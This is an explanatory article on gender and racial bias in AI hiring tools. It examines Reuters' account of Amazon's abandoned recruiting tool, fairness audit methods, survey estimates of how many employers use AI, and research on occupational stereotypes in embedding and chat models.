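# Stereotypes and bias in AI hiring tools: the Amazon recruiting case, fairness audits and what they have found

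## What does it mean for a hiring system to be biased?

Employers use software to advertise jobs, read applications, score candidates and, in some firms, conduct interviews. Much of the newer software relies on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. People call such software biased if it gives an applicant a worse result because of sex, race or another trait that has nothing to do with the job. They also call it biased if it passes one group of applicants at a much lower rate than another, whatever the cause. The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned, which marked down women's résumés. Researchers have since tested many newer systems and found mixed results.

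### Where software enters hiring

The American research group Upturn points out in *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* that hiring is usually a series of small decisions. (The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, is the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.) Small gaps at each stage therefore compound. If women advance at 90% of the men's rate at each of four stages, they receive offers at about 66% of the men's rate.

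The first stage is finding candidates. Software places job ads and searches professional profiles and social media for people who resemble an employer's ideal. Michigan Public's *Can bots discriminate?* (2023) reported testimony that such searches may overlook people with little presence online, many of whom are older.

Screening comes next, and it is the stage with the most applicants. By the end of the 2010s, a corporate vacancy drew about 250 applications on average, and companies typically interviewed four to six people, as Fuller, Raman and colleagues reported in *Hidden Workers* (2021), a study from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. The basic tool is the applicant tracking system, a database that collects applications, builds a profile of each candidate and tracks their progress. Many of these systems also filter and rank candidates. The employer sets a requirement,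 such as a degree or a licence, and the system removes everyone who lacks it. It then ranks the rest by years of experience, keywords or other preferences.

Some interview software only schedules appointments. Other products analyse a candidate's speech and facial expressions on video, or use games to measure cognitive traits, as the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian described in written testimony to the EEOC (2023). A program that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns could give a low score to someone with a speech impediment. In a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers reported by HR Dive, 34% of companies used AI for interviews, and half of those let the AI conduct the interview.

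The last stage is selection, where software can combine the earlier scores and recommend whom to hire. A person often makes the final decision to hire, but in the same survey, 35% of the companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage of the process, and another 39% did so only in the early stages.

### Three kinds of résumé screener

Much of the research concerns screening, and résumé screeners work in quite different ways.

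One kind of hiring system learns from an employer's past applications, each labeled with its outcome, such as "rejected" or "interviewed". The program breaks each résumé into features (a degree, a job title, the word "lacrosse") and adjusts a numerical weight for each feature until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, it then scores a new résumé by adding up the weights of its features. The score is in effect an estimate of how likely this employer would have been to interview the applicant. If recruiters interviewed 30 of every 100 past applicants who mentioned lacrosse and 10 of every 100 who did not, then, other things being equal, lacrosse gets a positive weight, whether or not it matters for the job.

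Hiring software might learn an employer's racial preference from past hiring decisions, even if the employer never states it. Pauline Kim, a law professor, made this point in January 2023 at the EEOC hearing *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023). She compared it with one of her first cases as a lawyer, against a temporary employment agency that sent only white workers to clients who asked for them. Later stages of hiring can add to the problem. If an older applicant passes the résumé screen but then struggles with a chatbot, the record of that could lead the system to rank similar people lower.

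The second kind needs no hiring records. An embedding model turns any text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The screener makes one list for the job description (call it *j*) and one for each résumé (*r*), and compares them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| × |*j*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line corrects for each list's geometric length. Real lists can contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two numbers per list. If the job is (3, 4), a résumé at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and ranks above a résumé at (0, 5), which scores 20/25, or 0.80. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) simulated this type of screener with three embedding models and 571 job descriptions, keeping the most similar 10%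 of résumés for each job. Every résumé had a name at the top. Because the name is part of the text, it can change the numbers, and a small change near the cut-off can determine whether a résumé is kept.

The third kind is a chat model, a language model (LLM) that has learned from large amounts of text to produce language in answer to a request. Its input is a prompt containing the job description, the screening rules and the résumé. It generates an answer piece by piece, in whatever form the employer asked for. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested six forms on four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs: a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a verdict on each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a plain pass or fail, and when the models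 chose between two résumés, the order of presentation affected the choice. The form also matters for bias, because a two-point penalty on a woman's score can move her down a ranking without changing a yes-or-no answer.

Some embedding models are built from the same networks as chat models, and Wilson and Caliskan call theirs LLMs. But embedding models and chat models do different things with a résumé, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

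### Stereotypes, proxies and kinds of harm

In this field, a stereotype is a learned association between a social group and a trait, role or ability, which a person or program applies to individuals regardless of their record. A screener that has learned to associate engineering with men may rate a woman below a man with the same engineering degree and years of work.

A hiring program can discriminate by sex without being told an applicant's sex. A proxy is a detail that reveals group membership without stating it, such as a degree from a women's college. Names, places and even word choice can also be proxies. Kim told the EEOC that forbidding a model to use race or sex as a feature will not stop it from discriminating, since it can exclude people through proxies. Deleting every proxy is hardly practical either. Wilson and Caliskan note that these details are often inseparable from the achievements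 that an employer has good reason to consider.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from members of a group, as when a qualified applicant gets no interview. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, whether or not a decision follows. For example, when a recruiter asks a chat model to describe a typical nurse and a typical surgeon, it might always make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man. Evidence of representational harm is not by itself evidence of allocative harm. Roy and colleagues observe that audits often report which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that the links change any decision.

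American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. One EEOC lawsuit involved a tutoring company whose age cut-off a woman discovered only when she applied again for the same job with a different birth date. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking procedure that screens out one group much more than another without adequate job-related justification. A minimum height is the standard example, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *EEOC Reminds Employers That Automated Decision-Making Systems Might Discriminate* (2023) lists it among rules that may exclude women. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

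### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A hiring tool can pass a test of equal treatment and still select two groups at very different rates. For example, some filters reject every résumé with a gap of more than six months between jobs. In the *Hidden Workers* survey, 48% of the employers who used software to rank or filter candidates for mid-level jobs screened on such gaps. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all able to do the job, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have a gap that long, many of the women because of a pregnancy or a sick relative. The filter would advance 90 men and 70 women. Changing the name on any of the women's résumés to a man's would not change the result, because the filter doesn't use names.

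A screener can also discriminate while advancing men and women at the same rate. For another vacancy, the women have stronger records, and 70 of 100 women would clear the pass mark, compared with 50 of 100 men. The screener takes points off every application with a woman's name, which pushes 20 of the women below the mark. It then advances 50 men and 50 women, even though 20 women have lost an interview because of their sex.

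| Hypothetical tool | Men advanced, of 100 | Women advanced, of 100 | Callback gap | Impact ratio | Can changing only the name change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on employment gaps | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 0.78 | No |
| Points off for women's names | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 1.00 | Yes |

The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups advance. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning threshold, and the gap filter's ratio is just below that.

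Researchers use a different test for each problem. A paired-résumé audit submits applications that are identical except for a signal of identity, such as a name, and compares the decisions. It would find bias in the second tool but not the first. An outcome audit, which compares the selection rates or scores of real applicants by group, would do the reverse. For example, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports disparities in the outcomes of deployed hiring algorithms. These disparities cannot by themselves show whether the software would have scored the same person differently under another name.

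People disagree about whether the gap filter is biased. Those who care about consistent rules will say it isn't, while those who care about who gets interviews will say it is, at least until the employer shows that people with gaps do the job worse.

### How many employers use AI to hire

SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. In that sample, 39% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

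Even 27% is probably too high for employers as a whole, since many small firms have no HR staff to survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 18% of US firms used AI in any business function, based on a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses. If respondents know what their software contains, the share using AI to hire must be lower. But applicants are more likely to meet large employers than small ones, and the share using AI in any function rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

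Other surveys give far higher numbers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from a different survey of firms, and weighting alone cannot explain the gap. Companies that sell résumé services report high figures for hiring in particular. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reported that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a survey of 1,000 HR employees, and CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) reported that 87% of hiring managers use it in at least one stage. These surveys count people who hire rather than firms, and a single use at any stage counts as a yes.

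The claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, use AI to hire appears to go back to Jobscan, a company that sells résumé tools to job seekers. Jobscan's staff check each company's careers page for a recognisable applicant tracking system, but they do not ask whether the company uses AI. They found such a system at 98.8% of the companies in 2019, and at 97.4%, or 487 companies, in the latest edition of Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026). The other 13 may have built their own.

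The wording changed as later sources repeated the figure. *Hidden Workers* (2021) correctly cited Jobscan's figure as a count of companies using tracking systems, although it also described such systems as "powered by AI". That September, the interviewer in the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (2021) referred to the 99% that use "artificial intelligence tracking systems". At the 2023 hearing, the EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, spoke more carefully of "some form of automated tool", and also cited an SHRM finding that nearly one in four medium-sized employers used automation or AI in hiring. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) used the phrase "some form of automation". In 2025, Wilson and Caliskan wrote that as many as 98.4% of Fortune 500 companies "leverage AI" in hiring, which is Jobscan's 2024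 figure for tracking systems. Fortune (2025) called AI hiring tools "ubiquitous" based on the same count, 492 companies out of 500.

The 99% figure covers large companies that keep their applications in a tracking system. Some of these systems include machine learning, while others only store and search applications. Automatic screening is still common. In the early 2020 *Hidden Workers* survey, 75% of US employers used such recruitment software, and more than 90% of users across the study's three countries had it filter or rank candidates. This screening doesn't require AI, since a simple rule can exclude applicants with a six-month gap in employment.

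## What went wrong with Amazon's recruiting tool?

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). It describes the bias in some detail but doesn't report how large it was or what the engineers trained the software to predict. The second omission matters because the usual explanation, that most of the résumés came from men, is enough to produce a bias in one kind of program but not in another.

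### What Reuters reported

Amazon began the project in 2014, shortly before a hiring spree that more than tripled its workforce, to 575,700, by 2018. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, set out to build software to search the web for promising candidates. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One person told Dastin that the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

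The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. It trained them on résumés, mostly from men, that Amazon had received over ten years. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

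Amazon edited the programs to treat the word "women's" and the colleges neutrally. The sources said the programs could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

### What the story leaves open

The account comes from five people who spoke anonymously, and only one of them gave the detail about verbs. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems but said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at the recommendations.

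Both statements could be true if recruiters used the rankings to find people and then judged those people themselves. A woman low on the list could still have missed a call from a recruiter, but nobody has shown that this happened. Retellings differ on this point partly because the story was published in different versions. Arab News (2018) printed an earlier version, under the same title, that lacks Amazon's denial.

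Poor recommendations, as well as bias, led to the closure. According to the sources, problems with the underlying data meant that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The results were close to random, and executives lost hope. The models could be both unreliable and biased, because a score can be mostly noise and still include a consistent deduction for one word.

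Some retellings get the dates wrong. Goodman (2018) wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, that Amazon dropped the project after a year, but the company had only noticed the bias by then. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool as under development in 2017, but the team had disbanded by that time.

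The retellings also add different details about how the tool was trained. Goodman wrote that it learned from the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, wrote that it learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. Weerts and colleagues also blame unequal hiring rates. Any of these may be right, but Dastin reported only that the models looked for patterns in résumés sent to the company. He did not say whether they predicted who got hired, predicted who did well in the job, or just looked for résumés like the old ones.

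The team that built the tool disbanded before researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chat models. Those models can also pick up stereotypes from general text, so Amazon's failure is a poor guide to how they will behave.

### How a word can acquire a penalty

An example shows how a program that predicts hiring could come to penalise the word "women's". The numbers are illustrative, not Amazon's.

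A hypothetical employer has records of 1,000 past applicants for a technical job. It hired 160 of the 800 men (20%) and 20 of the 200 women (10%). The word "women's" appears on 30 résumés, all from women, and the employer hired 3 of those applicants.

One standard method, logistic regression, works with odds, meaning the number of people hired divided by the number rejected. For résumés with "women's", the odds are 3/27, or about 0.11. For the other 970 résumés, they are 177/793, or about 0.22. If the model considers only this term, the term's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

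weight = ln[(3/27) / (177/793)] ≈ −0.70

A weight of −0.70 on a word halves an applicant's odds of being hired, so a predicted chance of 50% drops to about 33%. The word acts as a proxy for sex, and it gets a negative weight only because it was rarer among the people the employer hired than among those it rejected.

Verbs can get a positive weight in the same way. Suppose "executed" appears on 200 of the men's résumés and 10 of the women's, and that within each sex, applicants who use it are hired at the same rate as those who don't. Its weight is then about +0.13, because the word is a sign that the applicant is a man, and the employer hired more men.

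If a programming language appears on 90% of the successful résumés and 90% of the unsuccessful ones, it doesn't help a model tell the two groups apart, so it would get a weight of zero even if the job requires it. This may be why Amazon's models gave common skills so little weight. Incidental wording then has more influence on the ranking.

### Too few women, or too few women hired?

Dastin says the bias arose because most of the résumés came from men. In the example, though, the penalty comes from the gap in hiring rates. If the employer had hired women at the same 20% rate as men, the weight would be zero, even with four men for every woman.

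| Past applicants (illustration) | Hired, résumés with "women's" | Hired, all other résumés | Weight of "women's" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 men (20% hired), 200 women (10% hired) | 3 of 30 | 177 of 970 | −0.70 |
| 600 men (20% hired), 400 women (10% hired) | 6 of 60 | 154 of 940 | −0.57 |
| 800 men (20% hired), 200 women (20% hired) | 6 of 30 | 194 of 970 | 0 |

Doubling the number of women without changing the hiring rates removes less than a fifth of the penalty, while making the hiring rates equal removes all of it.

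Having few examples does make the weights less reliable. An employer that hires 20% of everyone would still, by chance, hire three or fewer of those 30 women about one time in eight, and the model would learn a penalty that only reflects bad luck. Luck can also produce a bonus, so this is not a systematic bias against women. This unreliability may have contributed to Amazon's near-random results. With 500 models and 50,000 terms, many terms probably appeared on only a few of the résumés that any one model learned from.

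A program that scores résumés by their resemblance to past ones can give fewer points to terms women use simply because fewer of the past résumés came from women. In the example, "women's" appears on 15% of the women's résumés. If "fraternity" appears on 15% of the men's, then 30 of the 1,000 résumés contain "women's" and 120 contain "fraternity". A program that gives points for each term in proportion to the number of past résumés containing it would give "fraternity" four times as many points, even if the employer had always hired men and women at the same rate. Goodman was describing this mechanism when she wrote that software designed to find similar résumés is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

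The public evidence doesn't settle which kind of program Amazon had. The low weight on common programming skills slightly favours a program that predicted an outcome, because the simple resemblance model above would give the most common skills the most points. But many text-matching methods deliberately discount words that appear in nearly every document, so they would also give those skills little weight.

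### Why the old records might favour men

If Amazon's models did predict hiring, that leaves open why women in the records had been hired less often. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, distinguish two ways training data can misrepresent a group.

In one kind of bias, called labelling bias, some people in the group have the wrong label, as when a prejudiced manager rejects good candidates. Suppose 40 of 200 women deserved the job and the manager turned down half of them. The hiring records would then show a 10% hiring rate for women, and a program trained on those records would treat the manager's mistakes as facts about the applicants.

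The other is under-representation bias, which in their paper means that a group's successful examples are missing more often than its unsuccessful ones. If the employer had hired 45 of 225 women, a fair 20%, but lost the files of 25 of those hired, the remaining data would again show 20 hired out of 200. Every label would be correct, but "women's" would still get a weight of about −0.70 if it appeared as before. Losing successful and unsuccessful women's files at the same rate would leave the hiring rate at 20%, so under-representation in this sense is different from having few women in the data.

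Face recognition is a better example than Amazon's tool of harm caused by too little training data about a group. Weerts and colleagues contrast the tool with commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph and failed most often on darker-skinned women, mainly because the training sets contained too few such faces. They note that Amazon's tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men. It may have predicted Amazon's past decisions about women quite well, which would be a problem if those decisions were unfair.

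They also raise the possibility that the records were accurate and the inequality arose before the women applied. If schools and employers had discouraged women from technical careers, fewer of the women who applied might have had the right experience. A model can partly allow for this if the résumés list the experience that explains the gap. When it considers all the terms together, it will put most of the weight on that experience, and the weight on "women's" will shrink towards zero. Otherwise, the model will use the word as a substitute for the missing information, and a fully qualified women's chess club captain will lose points because other women had less experience.

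*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a program that predicts job performance can instead, under certain conditions, reverse the bias of the people who made the original hiring decisions. Employers see how well people perform only after hiring them, so the program learns only from those who were hired. Suppose that managers score interviews from 1 to 10, that these scores accurately predict performance, and that the managers hire men who score at least 6 but women only if they score at least 8. If scores are evenly spread, the men they hire average 8 and the women average 9. A program that sees the résumés but not the interview scores will learn that women perform better than men with the same résumé, and it will favour women more strongly the harsher the managers were towards them.

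This result holds only if performance is measured fairly, the managers used information that the program lacks, and the engineers don't count every rejected applicant as a poor performer. If the program is instead trained to predict the managers' decisions, it learns their bias. The same ten years of Amazon résumés could therefore have produced either a penalty or a bonus for women, depending on what the engineers trained the program to predict, which Dastin's sources did not describe.

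*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) provides better evidence, from a firm whose training target is known. It used records of professional services recruiting at a Fortune 500 company to build résumé screeners. A conventional screener, trained on past outcomes, picked interviewees who were more likely to be hired than those the company's own process had picked, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. This shows that a screener can get better at predicting hires while selecting fewer minority applicants, although the study concerns race and a different firm, so it can't show what happened at Amazon. A second screener, which gave extra credit to candidates whose potential was uncertain, improved on the company's process in both hiring rates and diversity.

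### Why deleting "women's" was not enough

Amazon's engineers made their programs neutral to the biased terms they had found, but this might not have worked. Suppose that all 30 résumés with "women's" in the example also name the same women's college, and that no other résumés do. Because the two terms appear on the same résumés, a model might split the penalty between them, giving each a weight of −0.35. If an engineer then sets the weight of "women's" to zero, the college's name still lowers each of those applicants' scores by 0.35. If the engineer instead deletes "women's" and retrains the model, the weight of the college's name becomes −0.70.

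Terms in real résumés overlap less neatly, so usually only part of the penalty would come back this way, but there are also many more terms. Deleting "women's" also leaves in place the credit for "executed", which still favours men.

Parasurama and Sedoc measured how many such clues there are. They obtained 709,000 résumés of applicants to eight American IT firms and paired men with women who had the same type of degree and broad field of study, and similar skills and years of experience. They then trained programs to guess each applicant's sex. Their score can be read as the chance that a program, given one résumé from a woman and one from a man, correctly tells which is which. Random guessing would score 0.50.

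| What the researchers removed | Type of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | Neural network that reads words in context | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing terms | Neural network | 0.78 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Neural network | 0.54 |

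A simple word-counting program, which is probably closer to Amazon's, could still tell the sexes apart fairly well after the obvious clues were removed. The neural network did better on the same text, and might have done better still if the researchers had retrained it after each round of deletions, so that it could learn from the remaining words.

The terms that best indicated that an applicant was a woman included "ballet", "receptionist" and "wellesley", the name of a women's college. For men they included "forklift", "sergeant" and "scout". The 20 verbs that best indicated a man included "tasked", "inspected" and "founded", but not "executed" or "captured". The clues seem to vary with the applicants and the program, so one employer's list of banned words may be of little use to another.

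Deleting enough words eventually hides an applicant's sex, but it also removes information about the job. Parasurama and Sedoc could lower the score to about 0.70 before their hiring model got worse at predicting callbacks. That is a real reduction, but it still leaves plenty of information about sex for a biased model to use.

A program that can guess an applicant's sex won't necessarily penalise women. As Parasurama and Sedoc point out, something in its training must also lead it to use that information, such as data from a biased recruiter. In the fair version of the toy example, the word "women's" identifies women perfectly but has a weight of zero.

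*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) trained programs to identify people's occupations from short biographies, a task related to online recruiting. For each occupation, it compared how often the programs correctly recognised the women and the men who worked in it. Removing first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the gaps without making the programs less accurate overall, but significant gaps remained, and they followed existing imbalances between the sexes in each occupation. If recruiters searched for candidates with such a program, they could miss more of the women in fields that already have few of them.

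### What Amazon built next

Amazon kept what one of Dastin's sources called a "much-watered down version" of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another source said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

A leaked Amazon document from 2021 revealed a later system, Automated Applicant Evaluation. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, a trade-press article that drew on reporting by Recode, said that the system picked out applications resembling the résumés of high-performing employees. It could send applicants to an interview without a recruiter's involvement. If most of the high performers are men, scoring by resemblance can still give more points to terms that are common among men. The leaked document said that the system was "not evidencing adverse impact" (also called disparate impact).

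Amazon has since confirmed that, for some types of role, machine learning moves applicants forward before a recruiter has read their résumés. Recruiters review everyone else. The company says it checks whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race, and that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool. In a more recent account of its hiring, Amazon says it also uses software during initial screening to judge how well candidates fit a role. It says candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round. Neither account gives selection rates for men and women, so outsiders can't calculate an impact ratio.

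## How do language models learn stereotypes about work?

Amazon's models learned from people who had applied to Amazon. A language model learns about work mostly from general text, before an employer gives it a résumé. That text links groups of people with certain jobs, and the model picks up those links as it learns how people use words. The links may or may not affect who gets an interview.

### From shared contexts to similar numbers

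Early embedding models gave every word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. GloVe, a widely used example, counts how often words occur within ten words of each other, then compresses the counts into about 300 numbers per word. One version was trained on roughly 840 billion words of web text.

Two words get similar lists of numbers if they appear in similar contexts, even if they rarely appear together. If "she" is more common than "he" in passages about wards, shifts and patients, "nurse" will end up closer to "she" than to "he", even if no passage says that nurses are women.

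Counting word pairs can make a stereotype appear reversed. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers often leave common assumptions unsaid. A program that only counted such pairs would associate nursing with men. In the embedding they studied, which was trained on Google News articles, "nurse" was still closer to female words.

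They found the link between sex and work by doing arithmetic on the lists. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can use it to complete analogies. But the same method also gave:

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" included skipper, philosopher and architect. Some links were indirect. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words refers to a sex. A sport listed on a résumé could therefore act as a proxy for the applicant's sex.

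Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of how this might affect a search for computer science students. If two web pages differed only in the names John and Mary, a search engine that used the embedding could rank John's page higher. They did not test a working search engine.

### Measuring an association

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced a standard way to measure such links, the Word Embedding Association Test. They based it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words, such as women's names with words about family. The embedding version uses cosine similarity instead of reaction times. Each name gets a score:

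association = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

The test then compares the two groups of names:

*d* = (average association of men's names − average association of women's names) / standard deviation of all the associations

Here is an example with four names and invented numbers.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Association |
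|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.34 | 0.20 | +0.14 |
| Paul | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.02 |
| Amy | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Lisa | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.14 |

The men's names average +0.08 and the women's −0.08, a gap of 0.16. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, 0.10, gives a *d* of 1.6. The highest possible value is 2.

The actual test used eight names for each sex, eight career words such as "executive" and "salary", and eight family words such as "home" and "children". GloVe had a *d* of 1.81. Randomly dividing the 16 names into two groups of eight would produce a larger gap less than once in 1,000 tries. In another test, names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were, with a *d* of 1.41.

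These *d* values measure how cleanly two groups separate, not how far apart they are. If every association in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.6, so a high value does not imply a large penalty in a program that uses the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also urges caution, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

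Some of what the embedding had learned was accurate. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly GloVe linked 50 occupations with women, and the results had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect straight-line match) with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. An accurate percentage can still produce a stereotype if a program applies it to individuals.

### Pronouns and names in models that write

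A chat model first learns to predict the next piece of text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times out of ten in the training text, a model that predicts well will give "she" a probability of about 90%. Unlike GloVe, a chat model recalculates each word's numbers from the surrounding text, so the name "Jordan" can have different numbers in a sentence about a nurse than in one about a comedian.

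Researchers use pronoun tests to look for these links in a model's answers. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes one of the standard test sets, WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face". The model has to work out who "her" refers to. The correct answer is the designer, and it stays the same if "him" replaces "her". A model that gets only one version right is probably relying on a stereotype about designers or developers.

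Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found that chat models' responses systematically stereotyped occupations by gender. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) examined 22 models and found a similar pattern in the pronouns they generated. Almost all of them overused "she" for occupations stereotyped as female and mostly used "he" for those stereotyped as male.

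The amount of bias also depends on the language. *GRUFF* (2026) tested whether models kept using the right pronoun for a person in German, where articles and nouns often reveal a person's gender. It found less bias than in English and attributed this to the extra grammatical clues. Models may rely on occupational stereotypes most when the text gives few other clues.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found that four small open models link occupations with gender internally. They used word pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a female–male scale in each model's internal numbers, and placed 470 first names on it. The names' positions broadly matched the share of women among Americans with each name. When a sentence gave the person a mostly female occupation, the name moved towards the female end, and the model became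 more likely to answer that the person was female. Mostly male occupations had the opposite effect. In three of the four models, ambiguous names moved more than clearly male or female ones.

Names also affected the models' guesses about occupations. The researchers took 270 real biographies for each of 28 occupations, removed the names and pronouns, and inserted each of the 470 names in turn. This produced more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recognised pastors more often when they had men's names and dietitians more often when they had women's. One biography described a pastor who wrote religious books for sports fans. The model answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

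The internal measurements only partly predicted these errors. For each occupation, An and colleagues compared the link they found inside the model with the bias in the model's answers. The correlation was 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in another model, Mistral 7B. The internal measurements missed the bias for some occupations, including nurse and journalist, and wrongly predicted bias for others, such as physician and accountant.

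### What later training changes

Developers then train chat models to follow instructions and avoid offence. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to reject an openly sexist statement without removing the associations it learned earlier.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that direct and indirect tests can give very different results. They first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 standard bias tests. Some questions asked it to choose between people without giving enough information, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough. In 98% of these cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

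They then tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, using 33,600 prompts. In the word association task, a prompt might give the names Julia and Ben and a list of words about weddings and offices, and ask the model to write one of the names next to each word. The score is:

score = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no overall pattern, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and a negative score means the pattern is reversed. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were humanities or arts, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

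On average, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 topics. The strongest involved the word "black". GPT-4 once paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", which gave it the maximum bias score of 1. Part of this may come from other uses of the words, as in "a black mood". The bias was smaller when the task used African names, and there was none for Asian or Hispanic names.

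A second task tested the model's decisions by having it write short profiles of two people and then assign each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab names for lower-status jobs, such as secretary, and white candidates for executive posts. It also tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. These biases were weaker than those in the word associations, and one was reversed, favouring gay candidates.

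GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time, and that she should study the humanities 100% of the time. Forcing a choice can turn a slight leaning into a consistent result, because one person has to get each role. This matters for hiring because an employer who asks a model to rank applicants also forces a comparison. But the forced-choice task assigns people to different roles, while candidates on an ordinary shortlist compete for the same job.

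Bai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's associations predicted its decisions. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high with a fully stereotyped association score as with a neutral one. This is limited evidence that the associations caused the decisions, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt and its word list could have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the decisions to mirror the word lists, which may make them less like real decisions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

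Asking a model to reason before it answers may only partly reduce its bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) had Llama 3 8B reason step by step through WinoBias questions. The model's bias fell, but the remaining errors followed the same occupational stereotypes.

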